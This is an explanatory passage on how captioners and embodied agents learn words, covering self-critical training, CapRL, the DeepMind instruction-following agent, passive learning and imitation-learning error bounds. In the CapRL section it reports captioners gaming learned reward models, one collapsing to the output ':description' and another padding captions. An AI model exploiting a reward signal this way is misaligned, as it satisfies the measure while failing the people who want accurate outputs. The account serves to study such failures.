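Suppose greedy search gives "a pen on a desk" with a reward of 0.8, while sampling gives "a pencil on a desk" with 1.1. If "pencil" had a probability of 0.4, the gradient for its score is 0.3 × (0.4 − 1) = −0.18. Training moves the score against the gradient, so the score rises. The other sampled words also get credit, although only "pencil" raised the reward. This is a milder form of the problem that the DeepMind agent faces when a single reward follows hundreds of actions.

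Self-critical sequence training raised the best CIDEr score on the official COCO test from 104.9 to 114.7. By 2020 it had become the standard way to train captioners, according to *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020). That paper improved the results by comparing each caption's reward with the average reward of several captions instead of the greedy caption's reward. The captioner in *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) also used an average of several captions' rewards as its baseline.

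A higher CIDEr score didn't always mean a more accurate caption. Rohrbach and colleagues found that self-critical training raised one captioner's CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of its captions with a hallucinated object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. Hallucination increased in three of the five captioners they compared. CIDEr rewards matching phrases and may not penalize a single invented object enough. Although the captioner was learning from its own sentences, the reward still depended on the same fixed set of human captions.

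### Rewarding captions for being useful

Xing and colleagues dropped human captions from the reward. In CapRL, a vision-language model writes several captions for an image. Each caption's reward is the share of multiple-choice questions about the image that a text-only model answers correctly from that caption, which is the same kind of test as CapProbe.

The questions have to depend on the image, or the reward would allow the same shortcuts as the old VQA dataset. A large model wrote the questions, and the researchers kept only those that a smaller vision-language model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. This left about 75,000 images. They also shuffled the answer options each time, because language models can favour a particular position.

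Training compares the captions for the same image with one another. If $R_i$ is the reward of caption $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If four captions receive rewards of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the first caption more probable and the last one less probable.

The researchers applied this to a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and tested the captions by having a text-only model answer questions from them. The average score over eleven tests was:

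| Captioner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion weights | 39.9% |
| The same, rewarded by a caption-scoring model | 38.4% |
| The same, rewarded by a vision-language model as judge | 42.5% |
| The same, trained with CapRL | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion weights | 48.3% |

The caption-scoring model gave short captions higher scores, and the captioner it trained eventually wrote nothing but ":description". Training with the other judge, which scored long captions higher, produced padding. CapRL avoided both failures, but this test favours it because the test measures almost exactly what CapRL rewards. Using the captions as training data gives more independent evidence. A model trained on an existing collection of about a million images averaged 59.9% on twelve tests when CapRL's captions replaced the originals, compared with 57.1% with the original captions.

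A reward based on questions doesn't check claims that the questions don't cover. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes completeness, the share of facts in the image that the caption covers, from correctness, the share of the caption's claims that are true. If an image contains ten facts, a caption with five true claims and no false ones has a completeness of 0.5 and a correctness of 1. A caption with eight true claims and two false ones scores 0.8 on both, and CapRL would probably give it a higher reward.

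In their tests, CapRL's captioner scored slightly lower on correctness than the model it started from, 66.9% compared with 67.8%. They added a second reward, for which another model splits the caption into claims and checks each against the image. Training a newer Qwen model with 2 billion weights on both rewards raised the caption-based question-answering score from 50.1% to 52.8% and correctness from 70.2% to 70.6%. The two goals compete, however. On a test about text in images, rewarding only correctness reduced the question-answering score from 50.2% to 40.5%, presumably because a captioner can avoid errors by leaving things out.

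Xing and colleagues extended their method to video in *CapRL++* (2026) and added a term that discourages very long captions. The length reward stays at its full value up to 2,048 tokens and falls to zero at 3,072. On a separate caption test, the 3-billion-weight model's coverage rose from 59.3% to 73.7%, above the 72-billion-weight model's 69.7%. Its factual accuracy rose only from 79.3% to 80.5%, below the larger model's 83.8%. Correctness rose slightly in this study and fell slightly in the earlier one, but in both CapRL mainly taught the captioner to mention more.

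These methods weaken the contrast that Hermann and colleagues drew. A captioner trained with CapRL learns from its own sentences and the rewards they earn, so its words are actions in the reinforcement learning sense. They also affect what it can learn, because if it never tries the word "pencil", it can't discover that the word would have earned a reward. Xing and colleagues even used their captioner to describe 5 million images as training data for other models. But people had already chosen the images and models had already written the questions used to train the captioner. Writing that something seems to be hidden behind the mug doesn't change which photograph the captioner receives next.

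## How does an agent learn the meaning of words by acting?

Unlike a captioner, the agent that Hermann and colleagues built affects what it sees next each time it moves. It starts with no knowledge of words, objects or how to move.

### One episode

In the simplest experiment, the agent starts in a room, equally far from two objects, say a pencil and a fridge. The instruction is a single word, "pencil". At each step the agent receives this word and a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels (21,168 numbers). It then chooses one movement, such as a turn or a step forward, and the simulator draws the view from the new position.

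Suppose the agent turns left until the pencil is in the middle of the view and then walks towards it. The pencil gets larger in the image while the fridge moves out of view. When the agent reaches the pencil, it receives a reward of 1 and a new episode begins. If it had reached the fridge instead, the reward would have been −1.

A single reward isn't enough for the agent to learn what "pencil" means, because the 59 instruction words in this experiment name shapes, colours, patterns, relative sizes and relative shades. If the pencil is blue and the fridge is red, walking to the pencil would also be right for "blue". The agent can separate the two words only over many episodes, as it meets red pencils and blue fridges.

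### Four modules, one network

The agent's network has four modules. The vision module is a convolutional network that turns the image into features. The language module, an LSTM, turns the instruction into a vector. A mixing module combines the two and passes the result to an action module, which is made of two more LSTM layers. The action module needs a memory because the agent may have to remember a pencil it has turned away from.

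Besides the policy, the action module outputs a value, a single number that estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its current state.

All four modules start with random weights and train together. If the agent picks up a pen when the instruction was "pencil", the correction can change the policy, the embedding of "pencil" and the filters that process the pixels. Karpathy and Li's captioner was trained in stages, so errors in a later stage could not change the earlier networks. The agent's vision module is also not pretrained on ImageNet, which can teach a network to discard colour.

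### Learning from the reward

The agent learns with an actor-critic method from Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), who describe it in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The policy is the actor and the value estimate is the critic. After a few steps, the method compares what happened with what the critic had expected. The difference is called the advantage:

$$A_t = \big(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1}\big) + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

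Here $s_t$ is the agent's state at step $t$, $r_t$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V$ is the critic's estimate. The sum in brackets covers the rewards of the next $k$ steps, and the term after it estimates everything that comes later. The method then moves the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, A_t + \beta\, \nabla_\theta H(\pi(s_t))$$

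where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action $a_t$. A positive advantage makes that action more probable in similar states, and a negative one makes it less probable. $H$ is the entropy of the policy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. With a small weight $\beta$, this term discourages the agent from settling on one habit too early. Meanwhile, training moves the critic's estimate towards the return that the agent actually got.

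Suppose the agent steps forward, having given that action a probability of 0.3, and reaches the pencil nine steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward is worth 0.91 at the time of the step. If the critic expected 0.1, the advantage is 0.81, and the gradient for the score of "forward" is 0.81 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.57. If the agent had reached the fridge instead, the advantage would have been −1.01 and the gradient −0.71. Self-critical training of captioners uses the same idea but replaces the critic's estimate with the reward of the greedy caption.

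Even pointless turns on the way to the pencil get some credit, so the agent can learn which actions helped only by averaging over many episodes. To collect those episodes, Hermann and colleagues ran 32 copies of the agent at once, each in its own room, all updating one shared set of weights. Mnih and colleagues had found that running copies in parallel also makes training more stable, because the copies are in different situations at any moment.

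In this form the agent learned nothing, even after millions of episodes. Hermann and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards, since the agent receives a new image at every step but a reward only when it picks something up. The balance of the rewards may also make learning harder. An agent that doesn't know the words picks the right object half the time, so its rewards average zero, the same as if it never picked anything up. On average, it gains nothing by approaching objects until it begins to connect them with words.

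Reinforcement learning doesn't always fail in this way, however. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), also at DeepMind, trained a similar agent with the same actor-critic method in the same simulator, and it learned 56 words from reward alone. The rewards for right and wrong choices cancelled out here too, but the agent always started near the back of a small room with the two objects at the front, episodes lasted at most 100 steps instead of 300, and the rewards were 10 and −10. Neither paper tests which of these differences mattered.

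### Four extra tasks

Hermann and colleagues got their agent to learn by giving it auxiliary objectives, which are extra prediction tasks that share parts of the network with the policy. The agent trains on these tasks while it learns from reward:

| Task | Input | What the network predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-frame prediction | the current image and the chosen action | the next image |
| Word prediction | the current image | the words of the instruction |
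| Reward prediction | a short stored sequence of observations | whether a reward follows, and its sign |
| Value replay | a stored stretch of experience | the return, as practice for the critic |

The last two tasks come from Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), whose *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* describes an agent for mazes and Atari games that received no instructions. Each task adds a weighted term to the loss. In outline, the loss for the language agent is

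$$L = L_{\text{actor-critic}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{frame}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{word}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda_4 L_{\text{value}}$$

where the $\lambda$s set how much each task counts.

Next-frame prediction gives the network an error for every pixel at every step. If the agent turns left, a pencil in the middle of the view should move to the right, and the network can predict this only if its features encode something about where things are. This task needs no words, and it works even for an agent that wanders without ever earning a reward.

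Reward prediction addresses the scarcity of rewards more directly. Jaderberg and colleagues stored the agent's recent experience and sampled it unevenly, so that half of the practice sequences ended in a reward even if the agent rarely earned one. The uneven sampling doesn't distort the policy because the predictions are used only to shape the shared features, not to choose actions. With these tasks and another in which the agent learned to change what was on the screen, their agent reached 87% of expert human performance in 3D mazes, compared with 54% for actor-critic learning alone.

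When the network also receives the instruction, predicting the reward becomes a language task. In Hill and colleagues' version, the network takes the last four observations of an episode and the instruction word, and predicts whether the reward is positive, negative or zero. They describe this as judging whether the word matches the view. CLIP and similar models train on much the same task, but the agent's mismatched pairs come from its own wrong choices. In Hill and colleagues' experiments, predicting the reward sped up early word learning.

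The agent of Hermann and colleagues learned fastest with all four tasks together. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (November 2026) tests the idea behind next-frame prediction, that learning to predict how actions change a scene helps a network learn words. It finds that verbs benefit more than nouns, and that verbs for a result (such as "break") benefit more than verbs for a manner of acting (such as "wipe"). If this carries over to the 2017 agent, whose words nearly all named objects or their properties, predicting frames would have helped it less with the meaning of "pencil" than with seeing and moving.

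### Word prediction is a small captioning task

Like a captioner, word prediction takes an image and produces words, and its loss is the negative log-probability of the correct words. The instruction, which the agent already has, serves as the caption. The agent that Hermann and colleagues contrasted with captioning models was therefore partly a captioner itself.

An agent can learn a lot from this task before it has any skill. Suppose the instructions use only the 40 shape words. A network that ignores the image can do no better than give each word a probability of 1/40, for a loss of 3.7. If the image shows a pencil and a fridge, the instruction must be one of those two words, so a network that recognises both can give each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.7. The network could learn to reach this lower loss from the views of an agent that only looks around the room and never receives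 a reward.

Unlike in ordinary captioning, the agent's own actions determine which images it learns from. An agent that chooses at random is standing in front of the wrong object half the time, so its close-up views of a fridge may come with the word "pencil". Once it chooses correctly nine times out of ten, nine in ten of its close-up views have a matching word. A better policy therefore produces more accurate captions, which should in turn improve the policy. A captioner trained on COCO doesn't change its training data, so the annotators' mistakes remain however well it performs.

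It is hard to say how much of the agent's vocabulary came from this task, because the agent also acted and received rewards in every combination of tasks that Hermann and colleagues compared. Their result shows that reward alone wasn't enough in their rooms, but not that the agent learned its words mainly by acting.

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2018), at Baidu, have more direct evidence that a word learned by naming can guide action. The agent in their *Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World* moves around a small maze seen from above. A simulated teacher gives it commands and asks it questions with one-word answers. The agent learns to follow commands from reward, but it learns to answer questions by being given the correct answers, as a captioner would. During training, the researchers used some words, such as "watermelon", only as answers. They then tested the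 agent with commands that contained those words, such as one to go to the watermelon.

When the held-out share was one half, the agent carried out such commands 85.2% of the time, compared with 90.5% in ordinary training. This worked because the network uses the same detector for a word when it answers and when it finds a destination. The detector is the word's embedding, which the network compares with the features at every location in the image. Whatever the network learns about "watermelon" from training on answers is therefore immediately available for walking. Yu and colleagues argue that in a network like the DeepMind agent's, which first compresses the whole instruction into one vector, it would be almost impossible to predict how the agent would respond to such a word.

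### What the agent could do with its words

Hermann and colleagues found that an agent learned new words much faster when it already knew some. They gave three agents the same 20 shape words to learn. One agent had already learned 20 other shape words, another had learned only two words, and the third started from scratch. The agent with two words learned much faster than the one that started from scratch, so a large part of early training must go into skills that have little to do with language, such as telling objects from walls and walking towards them. The agent with 20 words was faster still. The researchers take this as a sign that knowing some words helps an agent learn more. But that agent had also practised telling 20 shapes apart, so better vision could account for part of its lead.

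To test new combinations, they trained an agent on all the single colour and shape words and about 90% of the possible pairs, such as "blue ladder". The agent could also follow the remaining pairs. They also tried the reverse, training on pairs and testing on single words, which requires the agent to work out which part of "blue ladder" refers to the colour. In other tests, the agent generalised "larger" and "smaller" to shapes, and "lighter" and "darker" to colours, that it had not met in those comparisons during training. No fixed set of pixels corresponds to "larger", since the same pencil can be the larger object in one room and the smaller one in the next.

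A network that ignores word order could pass all of these tests, because "blue ladder" and "ladder blue" would refer to the same object. Order matters in a later task with instructions such as "pick the pencil next to the mug". An agent that treats the instruction as a bag of words can't tell which object to pick up, and unlike CLIP in ordinary training, it loses reward when it picks the wrong one.

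Harder tasks required a curriculum, a series of lessons of increasing difficulty. In one task, the agent had to find an object in a room that the instruction identified by colour. It learned this only through four lessons, each with a larger layout or more objects and words, and only agents that had mastered one lesson could solve the next. In a final experiment, a single agent needed just two lessons to learn three kinds of task in a world of two rooms: picking out objects by colour, finding an object next to another, and finding an object in a named room. The rooms looked the same for all three tasks, so the agent could tell what to do only from the instruction.

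### A vocabulary spurt and a taste for colour

Hill and colleagues used a simpler version of the agent to study how its vocabulary grows. Their 56 words described 40 shapes, ten colours, two patterns, two relative shades and the directions "left" and "right". The agent could move in eight ways and typically needed about 60 moves per episode.

For a long time the agent learned hardly any words, and then its vocabulary grew rapidly. Young children show a similar pattern, which psychologists call the vocabulary spurt. Hill and colleagues repeated the comparison between agents that already knew two words and agents that knew 20, but without auxiliary tasks, and the larger vocabulary again led to faster learning. A curriculum also helped. An agent that began with two of the shape words and moved on to five, ten and finally all 40 learned the full set sooner than one that faced all 40 from the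 start. The agent on the curriculum had to average 9.8 points out of 10 over 1,000 episodes before moving on, which means choosing correctly about 99% of the time.

They also borrowed an experiment from child psychology. Suppose a child hears the word "dax" for an unfamiliar object, and then has to choose between something of the same shape in another colour and something of the same colour in another shape. Children tend to choose the same shape. The agent learned "dax" from black pencils, without meeting pencils or the colour black in any other context, and then had to choose between, say, a blue pencil and a black fork. Its choice depended on the other words it had learned:

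| Other words in training | Preference |
|---|---|
| 8 colours, no shapes | colour |
| 8 colours and 8 shapes | colour |
| 20 shapes, no colours | shape |

When trained on equal numbers of colour and shape words, the agent preferred colour, possibly because pixel values give colour directly while shape has to be worked out. Other researchers had found a preference for shape in networks trained on ImageNet. Hill and colleagues think this comes from the ImageNet categories, which depend on shape more often than on colour, and not from the design of the networks. The agent controlled its views of the pencil but not how often the teacher talked about pencils, so its interpretation of a new word depended, like a captioner's, on a mix of examples that somebody else had chosen.

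When the instruction was "left" or "right", the part of the network that combines vision and language received much less activity from the vision module than it did for other words. Hill and colleagues conclude that direction words are grounded more in action than in vision. That seems plausible, because the agent can obey "left" without knowing what either object is, but the amount of activity is only an indirect measure of what the network uses.

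### How far the results go

The instructions in these experiments come from templates, and most have only one or two words. Real users would use longer phrases such as "the thing you write with". The objects are 40 computer models, so every pencil has the same shape, whereas a photograph collection contains thousands of different pencils. These experiments therefore test generalisation more narrowly than captioning does.

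Hermann and colleagues trained each version of the agent 16 times with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, and plotted only the average of the best five runs. If five runs reached 90% and the other eleven stayed at 50%, the graph would show 90%, although the average of all 16 was 62.5%. This was common practice, and Mnih and colleagues had averaged the best five of 50 runs in some of their comparisons. The graphs therefore show what the method can do with good settings, not what to expect from a typical run. This makes the result for the agent with no auxiliary tasks more convincing, since even its best five runs learned nothing.

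Later work at DeepMind removed some of these limits. Hill and colleagues had noted that their agent, unlike children, could not learn a name from a single experience. An added memory and a prediction task allow the agent in *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (2020) to do this. After one exposure to a "dax", it can carry out "put the dax in the box". *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020) addresses the reliance on template language. Its agent, trained on template commands, followed instructions written by people at rates substantially above chance because it used BERT, a language model already trained on text. This improved the agent's language, although it meant giving up the principle of training everything together.

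### Other agents of the time

Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017), in *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, trained a similar agent in rooms from the video game *Doom*, with five objects and instructions such as "Go to the short green torch". They used no auxiliary tasks, but they changed how the network combines words and images. The network converts the instruction into 64 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each feature map of its vision network, and multiplies each map by its number, so "green" can strengthen the maps that respond to green. In the hardest rooms, where the objects might be out of sight at the start, the agent found the right object 83% of the time, and 73% of the time when the instruction combined words in a way it had not trained on. An agent that instead joined the instruction and image vectors scored 24% and 12%, and 24% is close to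 guessing among five objects. Given a suitable network, reward alone was evidently enough for the agent to learn from.

Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) used *BabyAI*, a set of 19 levels in a two-dimensional grid world, to measure how much experience an agent needs to learn to follow instructions, and the amount was enormous. Their agent received a symbolic description of the squares in front of it, so it didn't have to learn to see. Even so, to reach 99% success at going to a named object in a single room, it needed about a million episodes of reinforcement learning, or between 148,000 and 193,000 demonstrations to imitate. On the hardest level, a million demonstrations brought it to only 77%, which Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) raised to 90.4% in *BabyAI 1.1* with small changes to the network. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that learning would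 have to become at least a thousand times more efficient before a person could realistically teach the agent.

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) moved the problem to real buildings and human language, with 21,567 instructions, averaging 29 words, for routes through photographed homes and offices. The agent chose where to go and which way to look, but its image encoder had already been trained on ImageNet, and it learned to navigate by being told the next step on the shortest route. In buildings it had not trained in, it stopped within three metres of the goal 20.4% of the time, compared with 86.4% for people. In a separate test, it succeeded 38.6% of the time in familiar buildings and 21.8% in new ones. Much of what it learned about words like "hallway" and "archway" therefore seems tied to the particular hallways and archways it saw in training.

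## Why is learning from a stream that one's own actions shape a different problem?

The 2017 agent and the captioners of its time used similar networks, and in the word-prediction task they used the same loss. But they got their training examples in very different ways, which shows in the quantities their training optimises.

### Two objectives

A captioner with weights $\theta$ minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(I,S)\sim D}\big[-\log p_\theta(S \mid I)\big]$$

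where $(I,S)$ is an image and its caption, drawn at random from the dataset $D$. A situated agent maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\big]$$

where $\tau$ is an episode, with all its observations, actions and rewards.

In the first formula, the weights appear only inside the brackets, so they affect how well the captioner predicts the captions but not which captions it has to predict. In the second formula, the weights also determine which episodes occur, because the policy $\pi_\theta$ generates the episodes. CapRL falls in between, since the captioner learns from its own sentences but the images still come from $D$.

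The captioner's gradient is simply the average of the gradients for individual examples. The agent's gradient also has to account for how the weights change the probability of each episode, which is

$$P_\theta(\tau) = P(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms that describe the environment don't depend on $\theta$, so they disappear on differentiation, which leaves

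$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[G(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $G(\tau)$ is the return of the episode. The actor-critic method uses a refined version of this rule. The agent doesn't need to know how the room works to apply it, but it can estimate the average only from episodes it has played.

Suppose an agent starts between two doors, with a pencil worth a reward of 1 behind the left door and nothing behind the right. If the agent goes left with probability 0.01 in each episode, there is a 60% chance ($0.99^{50}$) that it never goes left in 50 episodes. Every return is then zero, so the estimated gradient is zero and nothing in the data favours the left door. By contrast, a captioner that is bad at recognising pencils still receives every photograph of a pencil in its dataset.

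The agent's data also changes as it learns. Once it has found the pencil and goes left almost every time, it rarely sees the right-hand room. If somebody later puts a mug there, the agent may not find out.

Another difficulty is that consecutive observations are very similar. If any two of $n$ observations have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as reliable as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

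independent observations. With a correlation of 0.9, a batch of 32 frames is worth about 1.1 independent frames. This is why it helps to run many copies of an agent in separate rooms, as Hermann and colleagues did.

Neighbouring frames are similar because of the order in which the data arrives, while the agent's choices leave a room unvisited and change its mix of experience. Researchers can study the effects of order separately by using a film that somebody else shot, because the learner's choices don't affect what the film shows.

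### Order without choice

*Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 221 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at various times between the ages of 6 and 32 months. A network learns words from 37,486 transcribed utterances addressed to the child and 600,285 video frames that go with them. The child influenced what the camera recorded but the network did not, which makes the network a passive learner.

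Its image-text objective is essentially CLIP's, with video frames as the images and utterances as the texts. In the test, the network gets a word such as "ball" and has to pick the matching image from four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Training | Correct |
|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs, 400 epochs | 57.3% ± 1.1 |
| One pass in chronological order | 27.5% ± 3.1 |
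| Chronological order with more replay | 36.4% ± 2.3 |
| BabyCL, 4 training steps per batch of new material | 41.1% ± 1.8 |
| BabyCL, 8 training steps per batch of new material | 43.4% ± 1.5 |

After a single chronological pass, the network performed close to chance. One likely reason is forgetting. During half an hour in the kitchen, nearly every correction concerns the kitchen, and these corrections can overwrite what the network learned in the garden. The contrastive loss may also work less well, because many of the "wrong" utterances in a batch come from the same few minutes and could fit the frame well.

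Replay mixes stored examples with new ones. BabyCL, the researchers' own method, keeps two stores: a short-term one holds the latest 10% of the stream, and a long-term one holds a random sample of earlier material, equal in size to 50% of the stream. It also groups similar frames to divide the video into events of about three minutes, without splitting any utterance. The network learns to match frames to utterances, to match two distorted versions of the same frame, and to tell which event a frame came from.

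The 30-point gap between the first two rows isn't purely an effect of order, since the shuffled version also went through the data 400 times. A fairer test of order would include a single pass through shuffled data. The third and last rows are easier to compare because both used the same number of training steps, so BabyCL's advantage there must come from something other than extra practice. It could come from the additional image tasks as much as from dividing the video into events.

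BabyCL also depends heavily on its memory. It can store more than half of its video and return to it, so it isn't really limited to one pass. When the researchers cut the two visual stores to 2% and 10% of the stream, its best score fell from 45.0% to 38.5%, only a point above the version with replay alone.

On a test with two-word phrases, such as "wash cup" and "fill cup", BabyCL came much closer to the shuffled version, scoring 61.0% against 63.1%. A single chronological pass scored 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. So chronological order makes learning harder, though memory can partly make up for it, and these results don't suggest that a chronological stream teaches words better than shuffled data. If agents have an advantage over captioners, it probably comes from choosing what enters the stream.

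### Choice without a difference in data

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) isolated the effect of choosing actions by training two learners on the same data while only one of them acted. They took the idea from Held and Hein's 1963 experiment with kittens and named the design after a tandem bicycle, where both riders travel the same route but only the front one steers.

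The two learners have identical networks with different random starting weights. The active learner plays an Atari video game, and both train on the same batches of the active learner's experience in the same order. The researchers let the passive learner play at regular intervals, but only to measure its skill.

Each network estimates the value of every possible action, meaning the return that should follow it. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. After action $a$ in state $s$ leads to reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, training moves the estimate towards a target, roughly

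$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The passive learner generally failed to learn to play from the data its partner had learned from. This happened across 57 Atari games and in simpler control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. After 100 million steps of training, the two learners ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of game states on average.

For example, suppose that moving left is really worth 5 and moving right is worth 3. The active learner estimates 5.1 and 2.9, so it nearly always moves left. The passive learner estimates 5.0 and 5.4. Because the active learner rarely moves right, the data they share contains almost nothing to correct the passive learner's estimate for that action. When the passive learner chooses its own actions, it moves right. An active learner with the same wrong estimate would also move right, but it would soon collect evidence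 of its mistake.

The collapse can happen even when both agents start with the same weights. In the forked version of the experiment, the researchers trained one agent and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on that experience. The copy therefore started as a skilled player and learned from data generated by its own initial policy, but its performance still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

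Bootstrapping, the use of a network's own estimates in its training targets, can spread an error from one state to another, but it appears to explain only a small part of the gap. When the passive learner received its partner's targets instead, the gap shrank only a little. The collapse also occurred when the forked copy learned to predict the returns that the original had obtained, which involves no bootstrapping. The copy predicted these returns well, but its estimates for rarely taken actions were wrong, and it chose its moves by comparing the estimates for all actions.

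The results point to two causes that work together. The first is coverage, or how well the data represents the actions a learner might take. When the active learner took more random actions, the passive learner did better relative to it. The game also sometimes repeated the previous action at random, but this made no substantial difference. More training on the same data made the passive learner worse, so its problem wasn't just slow learning.

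The other cause is function approximation. In a table with a separate entry for every state and action, the value of an untried action would stay the same, but a neural network shares weights across actions, so training on one can change its estimates for others. When the passive learner used the first four of its partner's five layers and trained only the last one, it performed about as well as its partner. It also did much better when it learned to copy its partner's estimates for every action, including those not taken. In some games it then matched its partner, which suggests that having information about the alternatives matters more for learning than choosing the actions.

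The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive learner's training data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did. A much larger and more varied recording may also help. Earlier work got strong results from passive training on Atari games with 200 million recorded steps, while the learners here drew on a store of the latest million. Enlarging that store for the passive learner mostly delayed its decline.

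None of the tasks in the tandem experiments involved language. The method is also especially vulnerable to errors in its estimates, because choosing the action with the highest estimate favours actions whose value the network has overestimated. A captioner doesn't face this problem in the same way, because its mistakes don't lead it to unfamiliar photographs. The experiments are therefore evidence that learning to act from somebody else's experience is hard, but they provide little evidence about whether a passive learner can recognise an object such as a pencil.

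### How mistakes compound

Many agents learn by copying an expert and receive no rewards. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of how machines learn to act in the physical world, gives the loss for the simplest method, behaviour cloning:

$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\big]$$

Here $h$ is what the expert had observed so far, $g$ is the task and $a$ is the action the expert took. Apart from the symbols, this is the captioner's loss. The difference comes after training, when the learner's own actions determine what it observes. The learner therefore causes a distribution shift from the expert's situations, which it trained on, to the situations it gets into itself.

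Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that small mistakes can compound as a result. Suppose a learner copies an expert over $T = 60$ steps, about as many as Hill and colleagues' agent needed per episode. In the situations the expert encounters, the learner chooses a wrong action with an average probability of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ per step. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the learner would make an average of $T\varepsilon = 0.06$ mistakes per episode.

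But a wrong turn might leave it facing a corner that the expert never faced. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong. Write $\varepsilon_t$ for the probability of a mistake at step $t$ in the expert's situations. A first mistake at step $t$ spoils at most $T - t + 1$ steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T - t + 1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t = T^2\varepsilon$$

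With these numbers, the limit is an average of 3.6 wrong steps per episode, 60 times as many as before. The learner reaches this limit only if all the risk falls on the first step, so that 6% of episodes start with a mistake and go wrong for all 60 steps. If the risk is the same at every step, the sum on the left is 1.83. In both cases, doubling the length of an episode roughly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

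Most mistakes are less disastrous because the agent can turn around. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a better bound for such cases. If a single mistake sets the agent back by at most $u$ steps when the expert takes over afterwards, the total setback is at most $uT\varepsilon$ steps. With $u = 3$, this is 0.18. However, $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into, and training on the expert's recordings alone doesn't ensure that this rate is low.

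Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing data. The learner first trains on an expert's demonstrations. Then it acts by itself, and the expert gives the correct action for each situation the learner reaches. DAgger adds these examples to the dataset, retrains the learner on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle.

Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game with a track that floats in space. A learner that copied a human driver kept falling off, and more laps from the human didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Mario game, the copying learner often got stuck against obstacles. Its expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the demonstrations never showed what to do right next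 to one.

DAgger gives the learner a correct answer for every example, as in captioning, rather than a reward, but the learner's own behaviour determines which examples it sees. In these games, training on such examples was enough to fix most of what had gone wrong.

The benefit was much smaller in a task closer to captioning, in which a program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its previous answer as a clue to the next letter. Training on correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. A wrong answer makes the clue misleading but doesn't change the image of the next letter. Similarly, a captioner's exposure bias can cause errors later in a sentence but doesn't change the photograph.

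### Does the penalty have to grow with length?

The quadratic bound became a standard argument for letting a learner interact with its expert. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that fixed demonstrations can often do as well. The older analysis starts from the error rate per step. They looked at whole episodes instead, and asked how often the learner departs from the expert at any point. Training with the usual logarithmic loss limits this directly. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected loss of reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

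$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner chooses from.

The number of steps doesn't appear in this formula. If each step can earn up to 1 point, then $R = T$, and the loss grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. Leaving out constant factors, the amount of data that limits the loss to 3.6 under the older bound now limits it to 0.06. Ross and Bagnell's worst case is still possible for a learner with those error rates. But a learner that starts wrongly in 6% of episodes contradicts so many of the demonstrations that training would almost certainly not produce it.

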